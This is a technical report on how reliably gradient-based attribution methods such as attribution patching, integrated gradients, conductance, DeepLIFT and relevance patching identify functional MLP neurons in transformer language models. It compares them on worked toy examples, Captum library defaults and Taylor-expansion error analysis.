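# Reliability of gradient-based attribution for locating functional neurons

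## Neurons, functions and the search for where a function is carried out

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each part of a neural network contributed to one of its outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its smallest working parts are neurons, which each take in many numbers and output one. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, want to know which neurons carry out a given function, such as adding two numbers or choosing between "is" and "are". They use attribution to rank candidate neurons, then check the candidates by ablation, which means overwriting the neurons' values and observing how this affects the output.

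Whether gradient-based attribution finds the right neurons depends partly on definitions. Researchers use "neuron" for different objects and mean different things when they report having located a function.

### What a neuron is

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this sum. After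 the last layer, the model converts the sum into one logit, a raw score, for each possible next token.

The neurons sit inside the MLP block. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the block's output, leaving out a constant, as

MLP(x) = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ, where hᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

Neuron i compares the incoming vector x with its own input vector kᵢ. The function f then transforms the result, in the simplest case by setting negative values to zero. This gives a single number, the activation hᵢ, and the block adds the neuron's fixed output vector vᵢ, scaled by hᵢ, to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues showed annotators the text snippets that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. The annotators recognised at least one pattern for every neuron, such as phrases ending in a time range, and an average of 3.6 patterns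 per neuron. This was an early hint that one neuron can have several functions.

Newer models such as Llama use a gated version. In the account of Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, each gated neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is the product of two comparisons:

h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x),

where Swish is a smoothed form of the function that zeroes negatives. The second factor can be negative, so the same neuron may add its output vector to the stream in one context and subtract it in another.

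The matrix that holds the output vectors is called the down-projection because it reduces a wide layer of activations to the width of the residual stream. Below, "neuron" means one activation just before the down-projection, unless stated otherwise.

A coordinate of the MLP output, by contrast, combines every neuron in the layer. The k-th coordinate is h₁v₁ₖ + h₂v₂ₖ + … + hₙvₙₖ, so zeroing it removes a small part of each neuron's output. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the residual stream are not special either, since one could rotate them, and rotate the matrices that touch them to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The activations cannot be rotated in this way because f acts on each one separately, so their axes are called a privileged basis. The choice of basis matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues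 (2026) looked for small sets of units that reproduce subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and the sets of activations were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates.

Some papers use "neuron" to mean a row of a weight matrix, the weights that produce one output dimension. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any row of the matrices in the attention and MLP blocks. Zeroing a row in one of the two matrices that feed a gated activation silences exactly one neuron in this report's sense. Zeroing a row of the down-projection instead silences one coordinate of the MLP output, and rows in attention blocks do not correspond to MLP neurons. Zeroing a row also edits the model and so applies to every input, whereas a researcher can overwrite an activation on a single prompt. Counts of "neurons" from studies that use the two definitions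 are therefore not comparable.

### Scores and removals in a model with two neurons

Attribution starts from a target, the single number to explain. Usually this is the logit of the next token, its log probability, or the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. Call it y. The gradient of y with respect to a neuron, written ∂y/∂hᵢ, is the rate at which y changes when hᵢ changes by a tiny amount. The baseline hᵢ′ is the value with which the researcher compares the actual activation, often zero, sometimes the neuron's activation on another prompt. The simplest attribution score multiplies the two:

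score = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) × ∂y/∂hᵢ.

With a zero baseline, this is gradient times activation. Libraries such as Captum offer it alongside more elaborate formulas. In ablation, the researcher sets hᵢ to a replacement value, runs the model again and records how much y changed, without computing a gradient.

Suppose the whole model is y = 2h₁ + 10h₂ + 1, and on some input h₁ = 6 and h₂ = 0.5, so that y = 18.

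| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 2 | 10 |
| Gradient times activation | 12 | 5 |
| Target after setting the neuron to zero | 6 | 13 |
| Drop in the target | 12 | 5 |

The score exactly equals the effect of removing the neuron. The gradient alone would have ranked neuron 2 first, because it measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each neuron's activation. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives an estimate of what each neuron contributed on this input.

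The answer still depends on the baseline. If the activations on a comparison prompt are 5 and 0.1, the scores become 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 and 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4, and the ranking flips. These scores are also exact, because replacing 6 with 5 lowers y by 2 and replacing 0.5 with 0.1 lowers it by 4.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that gradient times input, integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual value) and several related methods all give the same scores in a linear model. The scores of any group of units then add up to the effect of zeroing that group. This result holds only if the model behaves linearly. No method that gives each unit a single score can represent what units do in combination.

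Transformers are not linear, so for them the score is an extrapolation that uses the slope at the current activation as if it stayed the same all the way to the baseline.

### From input features to hidden units

Attribution was first used to explain a model's predictions by their inputs, for example by showing which pixels led an image classifier to answer "dog". *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), notes that most of the work has focused on inputs, and that researchers later applied the same approach to internal neurons. It also warns that such explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them, and that they cannot directly provide causal explanations. Both limits apply to everything below.

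In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) explicitly applied attribution to hidden units. They observed that many papers already speculated about the importance of hidden units, using the activation, or its product with the gradient, as a proxy. They proposed conductance instead, which is the part of the integrated-gradients attribution that flows through a given hidden unit. They tested it by removing the highest-scoring filters from an image classifier, where a filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. The predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters were removed.

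Researchers soon applied the same pairing to transformers. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Damai Dai and colleagues used attribution to pick out neurons that they took to express particular facts. They found that suppressing those neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The term "knowledge neuron" comes from that work, as does much of the habit of describing neurons as places where a model stores information.

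### Score, select, ablate

The usual procedure has changed little since then. A researcher chooses a task and a target, scores every neuron on a set of examples, ablates the few with the highest scores, and measures how much performance on the task drops. If performance collapses, the researcher concludes that these neurons perform the task.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, using six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and so have different right answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They scored neurons by attribution patching, which is the formula above with the second prompt as the baseline. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations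 on the two prompts, times the gradient of the logit difference between the two answers. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

Because the score only approximates a causal effect, they then replaced the activations of those neurons with the values from the other prompt and tested the model on every other task. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and on tasks in different domains by 2.5%. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter more for some kinds of task than for others, but it does not show whether they are enough to perform the task on their own, or whether the procedure would select the same neurons on a different prompt.

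Ablation is the test that counts, but researchers also use scores because they take much less computation than ablating every neuron. Testing neurons singly takes one forward pass, a complete run of the model, for each neuron and each example. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have 2 to 4 billion parameters and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. With the 1,000 examples per task used in that study, an exhaustive search of the largest model would need about 350 million passes for one task. Gradient times activation needs one forward and one backward pass per example and scores every neuron at once. Methods that average gradients along a path need several backward passes (Arora and colleagues used ten), but the number does not grow with the number of neurons.

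Even a search that ablates every neuron individually could mislead, because a function can be spread over several neurons that compensate when one is removed. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect, but removing several at once starts to disrupt the prediction. Testing all pairs of neurons in a model with 350,208 neurons would take about 61 billion ablations per example.

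### Four claims behind "these neurons do it"

A statement that certain neurons carry out a task can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own measurement.

Necessity measures how much more the task suffers from ablating the selected neurons than from ablating a matched random set. The random set serves as a baseline because removing any large set of neurons does some harm. Li and Subramani take the accuracy after ablating the random set, subtract the accuracy after ablating the selected set, and divide by the intact model's accuracy. If a model scores 90% intact, 81% without the random set and 36% without the selected set, necessity is (81 − 36) / 90 = 0.5.

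Sufficiency is how much of the behaviour remains when one keeps the selected neurons and ablates everything else. In practice, studies nearly always ablate only part of the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues, for example, ablate only the other MLP neurons in the layers that contain the selected ones.

Specificity is how much more performance on a task drops when the task's own neurons are ablated than when neurons selected for other tasks are ablated. Han and colleagues' comparison within and across domains is a coarse measure of specificity.

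Consistency is the extent to which the same neurons are selected across examples, samples, runs or methods. Li and Subramani measure it across examples. They collect the neurons selected in at least half of a task's examples, then calculate what share of the neurons selected in a typical example belongs to this group.

These can easily differ, as in a toy network that adds numbers and also picks verb forms. Two of its neurons, p and q, matter for addition, and the others are inactive while it adds.

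- If either p or q is enough to produce a correct sum, then p is sufficient, since the sum survives the loss of everything else. It is not necessary, because q can stand in for it.
- If a sum needs both, p is necessary and no longer sufficient.
- Now let verb forms depend on p and q as well. The pair is necessary and sufficient for sums, but it is not specific: ablating the neurons selected for verbs does the same damage to sums as ablating the neurons selected for sums.
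- Finally, give verbs their own neurons, and let p handle only the sums that carry a digit and q only the sums that do not. The pair {p, q} is then necessary, sufficient and specific for sums as a whole. On any single sum, however, only one of the two is at work, so the selection changes from example to example.

Real models show the same splits. Li and Subramani found that, averaged over tasks and models, ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' neurons did, depending on the attribution method. Yet only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example recurred in at least half the examples. The pattern was reversed for whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Recurring components made up 78 to 89% of those selected for an example, but ablating a task's own components reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more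 than ablating another task's under one method, and 5.4 points more under the other.

The six "an" neurons do better than most on two of the criteria, necessity and sufficiency. Shilov and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how far ablation moved the model's next-token probabilities. Ablating the six gave a median of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons barely changed most predictions. When they kept the six, plus four neurons that are active on a large share of all prompts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, the median was 0.053. As a group, the neurons are necessary, though no single one is, and they are close to sufficient within their layers.

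A sufficiency test can be uninformative without a control. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, kept only the highest-scoring MLP neuron in a small model trained for fact-checking, and 88% of the model's predictions stayed the same. When they kept one random neuron instead, 87% stayed the same. The model evidently got most of its answers without the MLP neurons, so the test revealed almost nothing about the neuron chosen by attribution.

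Papers also define these terms differently. Eswar and colleagues call a set of weight rows sufficient if zeroing it produces an intended change, which in their case is making a model refuse harmful requests. They call the set specific if zeroing random rows in the same layers does not produce that change. Both tests are reasonable, but neither matches the definitions above, and their test of specificity involves no second task, only a comparison with random rows. They expressly decline to claim that the rows are necessary, which fits their results, since two attribution methods selected largely different rows and zeroing either set made the model refuse.

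## What attribution libraries compute

The score in the previous section multiplies a neuron's activation, or its difference from a baseline, by a single gradient. Attribution libraries offer this formula and several others that take gradients at other points, multiply them by other quantities, or alter the gradients themselves. Some of the names are ambiguous. For example, "integrated gradients" of a hidden neuron can mean at least three calculations, which can rank the same neurons differently.

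The differences show up in a model small enough to work through by hand. Its input is one number, x, and its two neurons have activations h₁ = x and h₂ = x². The target is their product, F = h₁ × h₂. When x goes from a baseline of 0 to an actual value of 1, both activations go from 0 to 1, and so does F. Zeroing either neuron then lowers F from 1 to 0. Products like this are common, since every gated neuron in a model such as Llama multiplies two numbers that both depend on earlier neurons.

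The two removal effects add up to 2, but F rose by only 1, so here a method cannot both score each neuron by the effect of its own removal and divide the actual change among the neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues call a method complete if it divides the change exactly, meaning that the scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the target on the actual input minus the target on the baseline. In this example, a complete method gives each neuron a score smaller than the effect of removing it.

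### Which of Captum's methods score neurons

Captum is Facebook's open-source attribution library for PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* divide its methods into three families:

- Primary attribution scores each input feature's contribution to the output.
- Layer attribution scores the contribution of each neuron in a chosen layer to the output.
- Neuron attribution scores each input feature's contribution to the activation of one chosen neuron.

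Finding functional neurons requires layer attribution rather than neuron attribution, despite the latter's name. Neuron attribution mostly shows which inputs drive a neuron, whether or not the output depends on that neuron. In the example, neuron integrated gradients give x a score of 1 for h₂, because h₂ rises from 0 to 1. The score would still be 1 if the target were h₁ alone and did not depend on h₂. This is because neuron gradient and neuron integrated gradients have no argument for an output target, as the function definitions in Captum's *Neuron Attribution* show.

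Neuron conductance does take a target. It multiplies the target's gradient with respect to the neuron by the neuron's gradient with respect to each input, so the score is zero when the target does not depend on the neuron. Summing a neuron's conductance over all inputs gives its layer conductance, whose formula appears below.

### Scores from a single gradient

The simplest layer method is layer gradient times activation, the previous section's score with a baseline of zero:

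score = hᵢ(x) × ∂F/∂hᵢ, with the gradient taken at the actual input x.

Captum keeps the sign of the product and has no parameter for setting a different baseline. In the example, the gradient of F with respect to h₁ is h₂, which is 1, and the gradient with respect to h₂ is h₁, also 1, so both neurons score 1. These scores match the removal effects exactly because F is linear in each neuron when the other is fixed. The scores add up to twice the change in F.

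Attribution patching, which Han and colleagues used for their 46 tasks, replaces the zero with the neuron's activation on a second input, x′:

score = (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)) × ∂F/∂hᵢ, with the gradient again taken at x.

This requires one extra forward pass. The score estimates how much the target would change if the researcher replaced the neuron's activation with its value from the other prompt. With x′ = 0, the example again gives 1 and 1.

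The scores depend heavily on where the gradient is taken. At x = 0, both activations and both gradients are zero, so a version of attribution patching that took its gradient there would give both neurons a score of 0. A user can take the gradient at an unintended point by accident. Arora and colleagues point out in a footnote that one benchmark's path-averaging method (IG-inputs, described below) does not reduce to attribution patching when set to a single step, because its one gradient comes from the comparison prompt, while attribution patching uses the gradient from the original prompt.

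### Gradients averaged along a path

Integrated gradients (IG) began as a method for inputs. It draws a straight line from the baseline input x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the line and multiplies by the distance that each input feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1.

The path and the distance are unambiguous for an input feature, but not for a hidden neuron. One can move the input and let the activations change in response, or move the activations directly. One can also multiply the gradient by the change at each step, multiply it by the total change, or leave it unmultiplied.

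**Internal influence** moves the input and multiplies by nothing:

score = average of ∂F/∂hᵢ along the input path.

In the example, the gradient for h₁ at a point α on the path is h₂ = α², which averages 1/3. The gradient for h₂ is h₁ = α, which averages 1/2. Captum's code weights the gradients by the step sizes and adds them up, without using the activations. The result for each neuron is an average slope, and these slopes need not add up to the change in F.

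Internal influence can have the wrong sign when used to measure a unit's contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a hidden unit whose activation, −x, is passed unchanged to the output. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, but the unit's internal influence is +1 because the output increases with the unit's activation. They also found wrong signs in a real sentiment classifier.

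**Layer conductance** follows the same input path but multiplies the gradient at each point by the change in the neuron's activation there:

score = sum over steps of (∂F/∂hᵢ at the step) × (change in hᵢ during the step).

With infinitely small steps this becomes an integral. For h₁, which rises at a constant rate, the score is the integral of α² from 0 to 1, or 1/3. For h₂, which rises at rate 2α, the score is the integral of α × 2α, or 2/3. The scores add up to 1, so conductance is complete here.

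The sum follows from the chain rule, but the split is less intuitive. Swapping h₁ and h₂ leaves F unchanged, yet h₂ gets twice the score of h₁ because it rises mostly late on the path, when h₁ is already large and the gradient is steep. Conductance therefore depends on how each neuron responds to the intermediate inputs, as well as on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. In a language model, these inputs are blends of embedding vectors, which represent tokens at the network's input, and the blends need not correspond to any text.

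The original formula for conductance contains the gradient of each neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation study to 100 images because this computation scaled badly. A later simplification, which Arora and colleagues credit to Shrikumar and colleagues (2018), requires only the change in each activation from one point to the next, as in the sum above. Captum uses this simplified form.

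**Layer integrated gradients** move the activations directly. Captum's code proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the model on the actual input and on the baseline input, and records the layer's activations each time.
2. It draws a straight line between these two sets of activations.
3. At each point on the line, it overwrites the whole layer with the interpolated activations, runs the rest of the network on the actual input, and takes the gradient of the target with respect to the layer.
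4. It averages the gradients and multiplies each neuron's average by the total change in that neuron's activation.

Both activations now equal α at each point α. Each gradient averages 1/2, so each neuron scores 1/2. The scores again add up to 1, but the neurons are tied once more because the shape of h₂ = x² no longer affects how they score.

**Layer GradientSHAP** samples random points instead of covering the path evenly. According to Captum's *Layer Attribution*, it picks a random baseline from a set the user supplies and a random point between that baseline and the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference in activation. It averages the results over several draws, five by default. With a baseline of 0 in the example, the expected scores are 1/3 and 1/2, but five draws leave a typical error of about 0.13 in each score, so two runs with different random seeds can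 give noticeably different scores.

### Completeness in a network with a residual stream

Completeness depends on an assumption in its chain-rule proof, that all information passing from the input to the output goes through the layer in question. This assumption holds in many image classifiers but fails for the MLP neurons of a transformer, because the residual stream carries information around every MLP block.

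If we change the example to F = h₁ × h₂ + x, the added x bypasses both neurons, and F rises by 2 as x goes from 0 to 1. Conductance still gives 1/3 and 2/3, and layer integrated gradients still give 1/2 and 1/2. Each set of scores adds up to 1 because it covers only the part of the change that flows through the neurons.

For both methods, Captum can return a convergence delta, which is recommended as a rough check on the approximation. The delta is the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the target from baseline to input. In the modified example, this gap is 1 regardless of the number of steps. A large delta for MLP neurons therefore does not necessarily mean that the path has too few points, and adding points may not shrink it.

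Scores from different layers should not be added up as shares either, because an earlier neuron often has its effect through later ones, and both then get credit for it. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons that each scored at least 0.5% of the target, so the scores add up to at least 1.28 times the target. Negative scores elsewhere may account for some of the excess.

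### Three versions of integrated gradients inside a language model

Arora and colleagues devote an appendix to this confusion. They write that the original IG paper dealt only with inputs, and that later researchers extended the method to hidden units in different ways, which do not necessarily keep the properties that justified IG. They compare conductance with two methods from recent work on language models.

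**IG-inputs**, from Hanna and colleagues (2024), moves the input from one prompt's embeddings to the other's, as conductance does. It averages the gradient over the whole path and only then multiplies by the neuron's total change:

score = (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)) × average of ∂F/∂hᵢ along the input path.

Arora and colleagues call the path integral "misspecified" because it ignores how much the neuron's activation changes at each step. If the activation changes at a steady rate, the result equals conductance. In the example, h₁ changes steadily and scores 1/3 under both methods. h₂ does not, and its IG-inputs score is 1/2, compared with a conductance of 2/3. The IG-inputs scores total 5/6, so they don't add up to the change in F, and neither score matches the effect of removing its neuron. Internal influence gives the same numbers only because both activations change by 1. Rescaling h₁ to run from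 0 to 10, and dividing by 10 again before the multiplication, would reduce its internal influence to 1/30 but leave its IG-inputs score at 1/3.

**IG-activations**, from Marks and colleagues (2025), moves the neuron instead of the input, which amounts to treating the neuron as if it were an input:

score = (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)) × average of ∂F/∂hᵢ as hᵢ moves from hᵢ(x′) to hᵢ(x).

This formula doesn't specify what happens to the other neurons while one neuron's activation changes. If they stay at their actual values, h₁ goes from 0 to 1 while h₂ stays at 1. The gradient is 1 throughout, so h₁ scores 1, and so does h₂. Integrating the slope of a function of one variable gives the total change in that function, so running IG-activations one neuron at a time with enough steps gives the same result as activation patching, but takes several times as much computation. If the whole layer changes together,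 IG-activations is the same calculation as layer integrated gradients and gives h₁ and h₂ 1/2 each.

The formula in the main text of Arora and colleagues moves a single neuron. But they report computing IG with ten backward passes, and moving neurons separately would take ten passes for each of the 14,336 neurons in just one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Their code must therefore move many neurons together, so the scores are closer to shares of a joint change than to the effects of single replacements that the printed formula would give.

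Ten steps is also a coarse approximation. The paper places its points at 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to the actual value, leaving out the baseline, so moving both neurons of the example together gives 0.55 each, a total of 1.1 instead of 1. The formula in the main text divides the sum by the number of steps, but the appendix omits this division for IG-inputs and IG-activations. The omission would not change a ranking, but scores computed with the appendix formula would grow with the number of steps.

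Even specialists can easily mix up the labels. In its experiment on connections between neurons, the same paper labels the formula for the IG comparison as IG-activations, but its list of methods gives the name as IG-inputs and cites Hanna and colleagues.

Some evidence suggests that the choice matters in practice. Arora and colleagues report results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that a Llama 3.1 model needs for a task. On an error measure where 0 is perfect and random selection scores 0.74, IG-inputs averaged 0.10 and IG-activations 0.16. They tied on two of the five tasks, indirect object identification and arithmetic. Nearly all of the gap came from two sets of science questions, where IG-inputs scored 0.11 and 0.22 and IG-activations scored 0.30 and 0.37. Plain attribution patching,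 which uses a single gradient, averaged 0.08 and did at least as well as either. The benchmark did not include conductance, and because its units are whole heads and blocks, these results do not show which version ranks neurons best.

### Methods that change the gradient

Another group of methods uses one backward pass, like gradient times activation, but replaces some of the slopes in it.

**Layer DeepLIFT** compares the actual input with a baseline at every activation function in the network. Under its rescale rule, the slope of the function becomes the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Take a function that sets negative values to zero. If its input is −1 on the baseline and 3 on the actual input, its output goes from 0 to 3. The ordinary slope at 3 is 1, but DeepLIFT uses 3/4, the average slope over the whole interval. The score is

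score = (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)) × modified gradient.

Captum runs the input and the baseline together, substitutes the new slopes during the backward pass and multiplies the result by the difference in activation. According to its documentation, the method is comparable in quality to integrated gradients and significantly faster, but supports only a limited number of activation functions.

The rescale rule does not define a slope for a product of two varying numbers. Captum attaches its substitute slopes to the network's modules, and a multiplication written directly into a model's code is not a module, so it gets an ordinary gradient. PyHealth, a library with its own version of DeepLIFT, documents the same fallback. It supports ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and uses ordinary gradients for everything else. In the example, DeepLIFT then gives 1 and 1, as attribution patching does. These scores add up to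 2, which violates completeness, a property DeepLIFT is supposed to have. The gated MLPs of current language models contain a product of two varying numbers in every layer, and PyHealth does not support their Swish function.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** is a family of rules for passing the output's value back through a network while keeping the total the same at every layer. Captum's *API Reference* lists a layer version. For language models, Arora and colleagues use relevance patching (RelP), which applies LRP rules to the gradient in attribution patching. They developed the method at the same time as Jafari and colleagues (2025) and adopted that group's name for it.

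RelP leaves the forward pass alone. In the backward pass, it treats three quantities as constants with the values they had on the actual input:

- In normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its size, RelP freezes the divisor.
- Swish multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that itself depends on the input, and RelP freezes that number.
- Each attention head takes a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens, and RelP freezes the weights.

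The score is then the activation, or its difference from the activation on a second prompt, times the gradient of this simplified network. No gradient flows through the frozen attention weights, so a neuron that affects the output only by changing those weights in a later head gets a score of zero, even though ablating it would change the output.

After these simplifications, attention and normalisation are linear, but a gated neuron is still a product of two numbers that both depend on the incoming vector, so doubling the vector quadruples the product. Arora and colleagues show that the inputs times their gradients add up to twice the value of such a product, so total attribution would double each time a path crossed a gated MLP. They prevent this with the **half rule**, which divides the gradient by two wherever it passes back through one of these products.

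In the example, the output is 1. With ordinary gradients, gradient times input gives the two neurons a score of 1 each, for a total of 2, and gives x a score of 3. With the half rule, the neurons score 1/2 each. One level further back, h₂ = x × x is also a product, so the rule applies again and x scores 1. The total is then 1 at all three levels.

This conservation holds for a baseline of zero. In their experiments on paired prompts, Arora and colleagues multiply the same gradient by the difference between the two activations, so the attributions no longer sum exactly to the change in output. If the baseline in the example is x = 0.5, the baseline activations are 0.5 and 0.25, and F is 0.125. The half rule gives (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 and (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375, a total of 0.625, but F rises by 0.875.

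The table collects the results for x going from 0 to 1, assuming exact integration.

| Method | Gradient multiplied by | Where the gradient comes from | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | Activation | Actual input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution patching | Total change in activation | Actual input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Internal influence | Nothing | Average along the input path | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
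| IG-inputs | Total change in activation | Average along the input path | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Conductance | Change at each step | Each point on the input path | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Layer IG, or IG-activations on a whole layer | Total change in activation | Average along a straight line between activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG-activations, one neuron at a time | Total change in activation | Average as that neuron alone moves | 1 | 1 | 2 |
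| DeepLIFT, with ordinary gradients for products | Total change in activation | Actual input, with average slopes for activation functions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RelP with the half rule | Activation or total change | Actual input, with frozen parts and halved products | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Effect of zeroing the neuron | – | No gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Methods that give the same scores in this table may disagree elsewhere, because the example has no activation functions and uses a baseline of zero. The disagreements are more informative, since three of the methods rank h₂ above h₁ and the others rank them equal even with only two neurons and exact arithmetic.

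### Defaults that change the scores

A researcher who picks a method by name still accepts several settings that can alter the result without any error message.

*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch*, the library's own paper, warns that users need to choose baselines carefully.

According to the same paper, a baseline represents the absence of an input feature. But if the user doesn't supply one, Captum uses zero for conductance, internal influence, layer integrated gradients and layer DeepLIFT.

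The zero baseline in layer integrated gradients applies to the model's input, not to the neurons. The software runs the model on an all-zero input and uses the resulting activations as the baseline. Gradient times activation can also be described as using a zero baseline, but it always compares with an activation of zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on both the actual input and the all-zero input. Gradient times activation gives it three times its gradient, while layer integrated gradients give it zero because its activation is the same on both inputs.

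If a language model's input is a list of token IDs, a baseline of zero is a text in which every token is the one with ID 0. Layer integrated gradients can use this baseline because they interpolate only the activations. Conductance and internal influence interpolate the input itself, which is meaningless for token IDs, so the user has to supply embedding vectors instead.

Another setting, `attribute_to_layer_input`, determines which units get scores. By default, Captum scores the output of the chosen layer. If a researcher selects a whole MLP block, the scores are for coordinates of the MLP output, not neurons. To score the neurons, the researcher can select the down-projection and set the option to true. Selecting the Swish function in a gated block would not work, since its output is only one of the two factors multiplied to produce the activation.

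The path methods default to 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre integration, which is accurate with only a few points because it spaces them unevenly and weights each one separately. Layer conductance uses the spacing but not the weights. Captum's code takes 51 points and multiplies the gradient at each one by the change in activation up to the next, so the result is slightly low whenever gradients rise along the path. In the example, it gives about 0.32 and 0.65 instead of 0.33 and 0.67. Neuron conductance uses the weights but defaults to the trapezoid rule, although the description of the setting in Captum's source code lists Gauss–Legendre as the default. Neuron conductance summed over the inputs is therefore likely to differ slightly from layer conductance, even though the two are equal by definition.

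The number of steps also affects the amount of computation. Layer integrated gradients can score several layers in one call only if no layer feeds into another, so a transformer's MLP layers need separate calls. For the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the default settings require 1,600 gradient evaluations per example, while gradient times activation requires one.

The option `multiply_by_inputs` is on by default in gradient times activation, layer integrated gradients, layer DeepLIFT and layer GradientSHAP. Turning it off returns the gradient without multiplying it by the activation or the change in activation. In the two-neuron linear model of the previous section, that would change the scores from 12 and 5 to 2 and 10, reversing the ranking.

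These layer methods return signed scores, where a negative score marks a neuron that lowers the target. Researchers choose whether to rank neurons by signed value or by magnitude, and practice varies even within one paper. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues list some neurons with negative scores, such as one at −0.138. For the state capitals, they keep only neurons that score above a positive threshold, so that circuit could not include a neuron that strongly suppressed the right answer.

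## Where a gradient score departs from the effect of removing a neuron

The formulas above disagree with each other, but each can be compared with the effect of ablating a single neuron. Let F(h) be the target as a function of that neuron's activation h, with everything else that feeds into the later layers fixed, and let h′ be the replacement value. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its slope and curvature at one point, gives

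F(h) − F(h′) = (h − h′) F′(h) − ½ (h − h′)² F″(h) + remainder.

Ablation measures the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the score, which is gradient times activation if h′ is zero and attribution patching if h′ comes from a second prompt. The remaining terms are error, and the leading one depends on the curvature F″ and grows with the square of the change in activation. For example, if F = h² and h = 3, zeroing h lowers F by 9, but the score is 3 × 6 = 18, and the curvature term subtracts the extra 9.

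*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the remainder is at most L|h − h′|³/6, where L limits how fast the curvature can change between h and h′. Zhang and Wang compute the curvature term with one additional backward pass and add it to the score. This correction usually makes the score more accurate, but it can overshoot when h and h′ are far apart. In one test on Pythia-410M, a small research model, it raised the average error on the five most important attention heads from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the change from h to h′ into five steps and correcting at each one reduced the error to 18%.

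### Saturation

The Taylor expansion is least useful when the function is flat at the actual activation and steep further away. Let F = 1 − ReLU(1 − h), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. F rises from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At h = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times activation gives the neuron a score of 0, but zeroing the neuron lowers F from 1 to 0. The curvature at h = 2 is also zero, so the second-order correction adds nothing. Integrated gradients from 0 to 2 give the correct score of 1, because the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, which averages to ½, and ½ × 2 = 1.

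If the gradient were taken at h = 0 instead, the score would be 2, twice the true effect. Overestimates like this do less harm than a mistaken score of zero, because a follow-up ablation reveals the error, whereas a neuron that scores zero is never chosen for ablation.

Attention heads saturate too. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the resulting match scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose there are only two earlier tokens, and one has a match score 6 higher than the other. It gets 99.75% of the weight, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is about 0.0025. If a replacement makes the two scores equal, the weight falls by almost 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.015.

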